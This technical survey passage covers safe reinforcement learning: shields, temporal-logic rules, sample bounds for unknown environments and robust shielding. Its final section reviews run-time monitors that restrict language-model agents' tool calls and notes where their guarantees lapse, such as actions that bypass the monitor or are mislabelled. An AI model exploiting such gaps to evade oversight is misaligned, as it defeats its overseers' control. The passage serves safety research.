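Anand and colleagues describe a 2019 method as closely related to theirs. It improves learned controllers at run time by using a shield that can change their actions. The designer assigns one penalty to poor behaviour and another to each action the shield changes. An algorithm computes the shield that minimises a weighted sum of the two penalties' long-run averages under the worst possible controller behaviour.

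With simple costs, this can lead to the same all-or-nothing outcome as a fixed bonus for inspections. Suppose each changed action costs λ, each step at W costs 1 − λ, and the controller always chooses to work. A shield that never intervenes costs 1 − λ per step. A shield that sends the agent to C at every opportunity changes one action and allows one step at W every two steps, so it costs (λ + 1 − λ)/2 = 0.5 per step. The best shield therefore always intervenes if λ is below 0.5 and never does if λ is above 0.5. To get a shield that intervenes only some of the time, the designer needs a cost that depends on the time since the last inspection, which acts as a soft deadline.

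The weight also stays fixed once the algorithm has computed the shield, while an operator can adjust η at any time. STARs can take on new rules during operation too, provided the agent is then in a state from which it can satisfy all of them together. The older method's shield is optimal for the costs the designer has chosen, but computing it requires a model with transition probabilities, whereas STARs requires only a correct list of the possible transitions.

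## What can be guaranteed when the environment is unknown?

Shields, strategy templates and the calculation of the winning region all require a correct list of the possible transitions. A designer who doesn't know whether a rush can break the machine has no such list. No experiment can settle whether it can, and the attainable reward depends on the answer.

### Why no number of trials is enough

The supremum under the machine's rule is 30 if q = 0, but 10 for any positive q. Suppose the designer tests 1,000 rushes on spare machines and no machine breaks. That result is certain if q = 0, but has a probability of about 0.9 if q = 0.0001. A million tests without a break also have a probability of about 0.9 if q is one in ten million. However many tests the designer runs, some positive q would almost certainly produce the same record as q = 0.

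An agent that wrongly assumes rushing is harmless, and keeps rushing, will break the machine with probability one, while one that avoids rushing unnecessarily gives up 20 of the 30 in reward it could have earned. Testing on the real machine doesn't help, because even one rush carries a risk of q and the rule allows no risk.

Without the rule, a small error in the estimate of q would barely change the value of rushing forever, which is 30 if q = 0 and 29.9997 if q is one in a million. The jump comes entirely from requiring the rule to hold with probability one.

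The agent can still follow the rule if the designer knows that "work", "go" and "return" are harmless. It then never rushes, and it risks only losing reward. If the designer doesn't know of any harmless action, the agent may also be unable to follow the rule.

### Rules that no finite sample can teach

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied agents that start without such knowledge and try to satisfy an LTL rule with the highest possible probability. They looked for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which requires the algorithm to return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

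In their introductory example, the agent has two actions. One leads to a goal with probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. It doesn't know which action is which, and until it has seen one of these moves it can only guess. To keep the probability of a wrong choice below δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples if p = 0.1, about 2,300 if p = 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it cannot tell how many samples are enough.

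Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL rule has a PAC guarantee in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the rule is satisfied. "Do not break the machine in the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never break the machine", "get to C at least once" and "visit C again and again" do not.

The proof uses the fact that every rule without such a limit has a run that repeats a loop forever, but where a change after any number of rounds could reverse whether the run satisfies the rule. For example, a machine that alternates between W and C forever satisfies the rule about inspections, but it breaks the rule if it stops inspecting for good, even after a million rounds. Yang and colleagues use such a run to construct two environments that are as hard to tell apart as the two in their example.

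In an experiment with several existing learning algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues with two discount factors, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy in 90% of attempts rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. This supports the theorem, but it also shows that these algorithms work when the critical transition is common enough.

### Assumptions that remove the obstacle

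One remedy is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If rushing either never breaks the machine or breaks it with a probability of at least 1 in 100, then 299 rushes without a break are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it never does. If the minimum is 1 in a million, the designer needs about three million such rushes. The assumption treats less likely accidents as impossible, so it sets the same unstated threshold as leaving remote accidents out of the model.

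A limit on how long the environment takes to settle down can play the same role. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the time after which finite runs, with high probability, match the recurrent behaviour of infinite runs. Its algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in this time and the other usual quantities. For a machine that always rushes, this time is of the order of 1/q, because the run settles only when the machine breaks. A designer who assumes a limit on this time therefore also assumes that q is either zero or not too small.

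Yang and colleagues list two weaker options. An algorithm can return a policy together with the smallest tolerance ε it can guarantee, although ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing. The designer can instead change the rule to one that gives little weight to distant events. Alur and colleagues show that their discounted version of LTL is PAC-learnable without knowing the probabilities. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the rule and q at one in a million, an agent that always rushes loses only about 0.000009 of its score on "never break the machine". The learner therefore doesn't need to detect such a small q, but the score no longer measures whether the rule holds.

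The strongest assumption is that the designer knows exactly which transitions are possible. That knowledge determines whether q is zero and leaves only the probabilities and rewards to learn.

### Learning while keeping a recurring rule

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, assume that the agent knows the possible transitions and a lower bound on their probabilities. It learns the probabilities and rewards as it runs. It must satisfy a parity condition throughout while aiming for a high average reward.

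Their main results are for an MDP that forms a single end component, so exploring never traps the agent. The machine has this property once the designer has deleted "rush" and X. A policy for it looks like this:

1. Choose "work" and "go" at random for long enough to estimate the probabilities and rewards.
2. Compute the best policy for the estimated model and follow it for a fixed, large number of steps.
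3. Choose at random again for as many steps as there are states, then go back to following the computed policy.

For the machine, each later random phase lasts two steps. If the agent starts such a phase at W, it reaches C during the phase with probability 3/4. If it follows the computed policy for 1,000 steps between phases, a detour takes up at most 3 of every 1,002 steps. The agent satisfies the rule even if its estimates are wrong, as it would with any exploration that never stops.

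For a general parity condition, the agent must first find a suitable part of the environment and stay there. Křetínský and colleagues prove that, for any ε and δ, some finite-memory policy satisfies the rule almost surely and comes within ε of the best average reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The initial exploration can be very long, because their bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

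In general, no finite-memory policy can guarantee more than near-optimality with high probability, because it has to stop refining its estimates at some point, and an unlucky sample may have misled it by then. With unlimited memory, the agent can keep learning in ever-longer phases, and it attains the best average reward with probability one under a Büchi condition whose target lies in the single end component. But if a rule forces the agent to choose between two regions and stop visiting the state that connects them, the agent must eventually stop comparing them, so even unlimited memory guarantees only near-optimality with high probability.

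Another policy satisfies the rule surely, meaning on every possible run, provided the agent can force this whatever the outcomes of its actions. The agent pursues reward over successive stretches of time and checks whether it visited the required states in each one. If it didn't, it switches permanently to a strategy that satisfies the rule whatever happens. The stretches grow longer so that the probability of ever switching stays below δ, and keeping track of them takes infinite memory. The average reward is still within ε of the best average with probability at least 1 − δ, but the best average is now the one attainable under the stricter rule.

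If there are several end components, the agent may have to take an irreversible step without knowing where the alternatives lead. The guarantee then covers only the component in which the agent ends up. Křetínský and colleagues leave open how it should choose among such steps.

These results do not apply to discounted reward earned during learning. With γ = 0.9, an agent that explores for the first 1,000 steps has by then collected nearly all the discounted reward it will get. A guarantee of near-optimal discounted reward makes sense only if the agent learns beforehand, in a simulator or in earlier episodes.

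### Shields built from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* constructs a shield from such earlier experience. For each transition, the designer counts how often it occurred and computes an interval that contains its true probability with a chosen confidence. These intervals define a robust MDP, an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities for every state and action.

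The shield then applies the risk-budget method as if an adversary chose the worst probabilities from these sets.

Suppose 1,000 tested rushes have all left the machine intact. The 95% interval for q runs from 0 to 0.0037. An agent with a risk budget of 1% can rush twice with certainty, since the worst-case risk of two rushes is about 0.7%. After 10,000 tests without a break, the upper limit falls to 0.00037, so the agent can rush 27 times. If rushing is harmless, an agent that rushes twice and then works earns 13.8, and one that rushes 27 times earns 28.8.

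With a budget of zero, the shield blocks rushing forever, because the upper limit on q stays positive after any number of tests. To rule out breaking the rule, the designer again has to assume a minimum transition probability or know the graph.

The paper proves that every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit in the real environment, both during and after training, if all the intervals contain the true probabilities. The confidence level must therefore apply to all the intervals together. In a model with 1,000 transitions, spreading a 5% chance of error evenly over the intervals raises the upper limit on q after 1,000 tests from 0.0037 to 0.0105. Because the confidence level refers to the data rather than to each run, the shield may exceed its risk limit every time it is used if the intervals are wrong.

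A second theorem bounds the lost reward. As the intervals shrink, the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy. For discounted reward, the proof follows a good policy for T steps and then switches to a cautious one, much as a switching policy does. The proof requires a policy whose worst-case risk is strictly below the risk limit, and no such policy exists if that limit is zero. Both theorems apply only to safety rules.

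The experiments covered two versions each of a data-buffer task, Pacman, and a grid world with bombs, with permitted violation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.5. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and set the overall confidence to 95%. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as in the Pacman version with slippery movement. Where a shield existed, it met the limit in the tests, and rewards rose towards those of a shield built with full knowledge of the environment as samples were added. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward at first, but frequently exceeded its risk limit.

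Each safety evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results were averaged over three training runs. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would complete 15 without a failure almost half the time, so these tests cannot confirm a limit of 1%, and the case for safety depends on the proof.

### How many samples recurrence needs

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) considers an agent with two sets of target states and no separate reward. The agent maximises the probability of visiting the first set infinitely often, subject to visiting the second infinitely often with at least a given probability.

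Requiring the rule to hold only with some probability below one changes which policies are enough. In one example, the agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving leads to a goal or a trap with equal probability. If the risk of the trap may be at most 0.1, the agent should leave with a total probability of 0.2. A stationary policy cannot do this, because it either never leaves or eventually leaves with probability one. The agent has to make a single random draw at the start and stick to the result. Wagner and colleagues prove that a draw between two randomised stationary policies is always enough. So is a draw between two deterministic ones, if the agent also has one bit of memory recording which target set it visited last.

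Their learning algorithm uses a simulator that can sample any action from any state. From the observed transitions, it works out the maximal end components, where the agent can remain for ever. It then treats each component as a single state and looks for the best way to reach the right ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples for each state and action is proportional to

1/p + B/ε².

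Here p is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside the end components. B is an upper bound on the expected time before the agent settles into its recurrent states, under any deterministic, stationary policy. For B = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the second term alone is 10 million.

Wagner and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on p. In their example, one action gives the agent a probability of 1/2 of visiting targets forever. Another leads to a place from which it returns to a target with probability β. If β is zero, the first action is best, but if β is positive, repeating the second satisfies the rule with probability one. The agent has the same difficulty detecting a tiny probability here as in the machine example, although here that probability helps the agent rather than harming it.

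In the machine, an agent that always rushes takes 1/q steps on average to settle in X, so a bound of B = 1,000 implies that q is either zero or at least 0.001.

The algorithm guarantees the required probability only to within ε. When ε = 0.01, a designer who asks for recurrence with probability one may get a policy that achieves it with probability 0.99. For designers who don't know p or B, Wagner and colleagues repeat the calculation with more samples, a larger B and a smaller ε each time. The errors tend to zero with probability one, but the agent cannot tell when they have become small enough.

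### Shields that learn as they go

*RECREG* trains two policies at once, one to maximise reward and one to minimise risk. A shield allows the reward policy's action only if the safe policy could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's threshold. Otherwise the safe policy acts. If the checks are correct and the thresholds add up to at most the total permitted risk, every reward-seeking policy is safe under this shield.

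How the risk is divided over time affects the reward. One of the suggested schedules gives step t the share 6/(π²(t + 1)²) of the total, and the shares add up to 1. With a total of 1% and q = 0.001, the machine can rush only in the first two steps, which earns about 13.8. Ten rushes would carry a total risk of about 1% and earn nearly 22.9. *RECREG* therefore also describes a running budget from which the shield deducts only the immediate risk of each action.

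When the transition probabilities are known, the shield is safe from the start. In four tasks of this kind, it got more reward than the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. *RECREG* attributes this to a simpler choice of actions, which makes learning easier. Each method's measured safety fell below the required level in one task, by 0.009 and 0.005, which is within measurement uncertainty.

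When the probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate them from experience, but the guarantee applies only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. Let H be the number of steps within which an action's danger must become apparent, and ε′ the permitted error. The required number of visits grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states. For H = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and three states, this is 300 million, not counting a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. With q = 0.1, that many rushes would break the machine about 30 million times. The theorem also sums the chance of an incorrect check over all steps, so in an infinite run these chances must shrink quickly for the guarantee to be meaningful.

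A version without a model learns the risks directly and is guaranteed to be safe only once learning has converged. In the experiments with small state spaces, both versions met the safety requirement in almost all cases. These results come from the last 100 training episodes, so they don't show how many violations occurred earlier. A neural-network version reduced violations in the video game Seaquest, but its safety depends on how accurately it has learned to predict the game.

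Repeatedly updating the shield causes a further statistical problem. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate a set of states in which an agent can remain for N steps with high probability. Their confidence statement applies to a set chosen in advance. It does not automatically apply if the designer uses the same data to search for the set and then keeps updating the shield. They therefore describe the repeated procedure as a practical template that needs a separate proof of safety. Their risk limit also covers only N steps, not the whole run.

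### Labels, abstractions and hidden states

Even a correct calculation can fail to guarantee the rule if the program mislabels states. Suppose a sensor tells the agent when it is at C, but raises a false signal at W once in a million steps. An agent that always works would then register infinitely many inspections with probability one, without ever making any. Missed signals do less harm, because infinitely many visits still produce infinitely many signals even if the sensor independently misses half of the visits.

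For the rule "never break the machine", a missed signal can hide a violation, and false signals at any fixed positive rate would make it impossible to keep the rule, as judged from the recorded signals, with probability one. Robust Shielding takes the labels as given, so its confidence level does not account for errors in them.

Shields also rely on abstraction, usually ignoring details that don't affect safety. In the Pacman experiments, the game has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. The shield leaves out the coins, which reduces the model to 4,624 states. This is sound because the ghost's movements don't depend on the coins. If the ghost sped up whenever Pacman collected a coin, the same abstraction would give wrong probabilities, and more samples wouldn't correct them.

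The theorem about reward needs the stricter condition that the history the shield observes determines the full history. The coins meet this condition because Pacman's past positions determine which ones are left. Without this condition, a policy could be safe because of details the shield cannot observe, so the shield could not verify that the policy is safe.

Finally, the agent must observe everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the first rush always leaves an invisible crack, and each later rush breaks a cracked machine half the time. A designer who tests one rush on each of 10,000 new machines will see no breaks. The estimate for a new machine is right, but the agent cannot distinguish a new machine from a cracked one, and its second rush has a 0.5 probability of breaking the machine. The model needs a separate state for a cracked machine, and the agent must be able to detect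 the crack or remember that it has already rushed.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Language models act as agents by calling tools, such as a program that books a train. The designer has no exact transition model of the language model or of the services it calls. A run-time monitor can still guarantee some temporal rules, because it can check each call before the call takes effect. Similarly, a shield can enforce "never rush" even when it is unknown whether a rush would break the machine.

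*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, a system that translates rules about tool calls into first-order logic and restricts the language model's output during generation so that the calls obey them. In tests on several benchmarks with models of different sizes, the agents always followed the rules and caused no harm as the benchmarks define it. They completed at least as many tasks as agents with earlier safeguards. Language models can also translate a policy from ordinary language into formal rules, but the guarantee then covers those rules, which may not match the policy.

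*VIGIL* (2026) checks the whole sequence of calls so far. Its rules can require one action before another, or forbid data from flowing to certain places. For each decision, it uses a solver to check whether the recorded calls and the rule are logically consistent. If they aren't, the solver's output identifies the call responsible.

*MENTOR* (2026) also takes the results of calls into account. In its travel example, the agent must check the distance between two places before it books a journey between them. The monitor applies the rule to the specific places, so a check for one route doesn't permit a booking on another. The monitor can also require the agent to complete certain tasks before it finishes.

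The monitor can enforce that last requirement, which looks like a liveness rule, only as a safety rule, "never finish while a task is open". It cannot make the booking service accept a booking, so if every attempt fails, the agent never finishes and never completes the task. Recurring obligations such as the machine's inspections have no direct counterpart in rules about finite runs.

The restriction may matter little for present uses. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that all 15 practical agent policies in its evaluation were safety rules. But its monitors handle only safety rules, and 15 policies are too few to show that designers rarely need other kinds of rule.

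The monitor can guarantee that a rule forbidding certain calls is never broken, however likely the model is to propose such a call, if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor recognises it correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing such rules, argues that safety is a matter of probability for agents whose behaviour is random. That is true of what the model will propose and what a permitted call will cause, but not of whether a blocked call takes effect.

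*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain, a model of how likely the agent is to move from one situation to another, and uses it to calculate the probability that permitted actions will lead to a violation. The monitor can then intervene before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The accuracy of this forecast depends on the learned chain.
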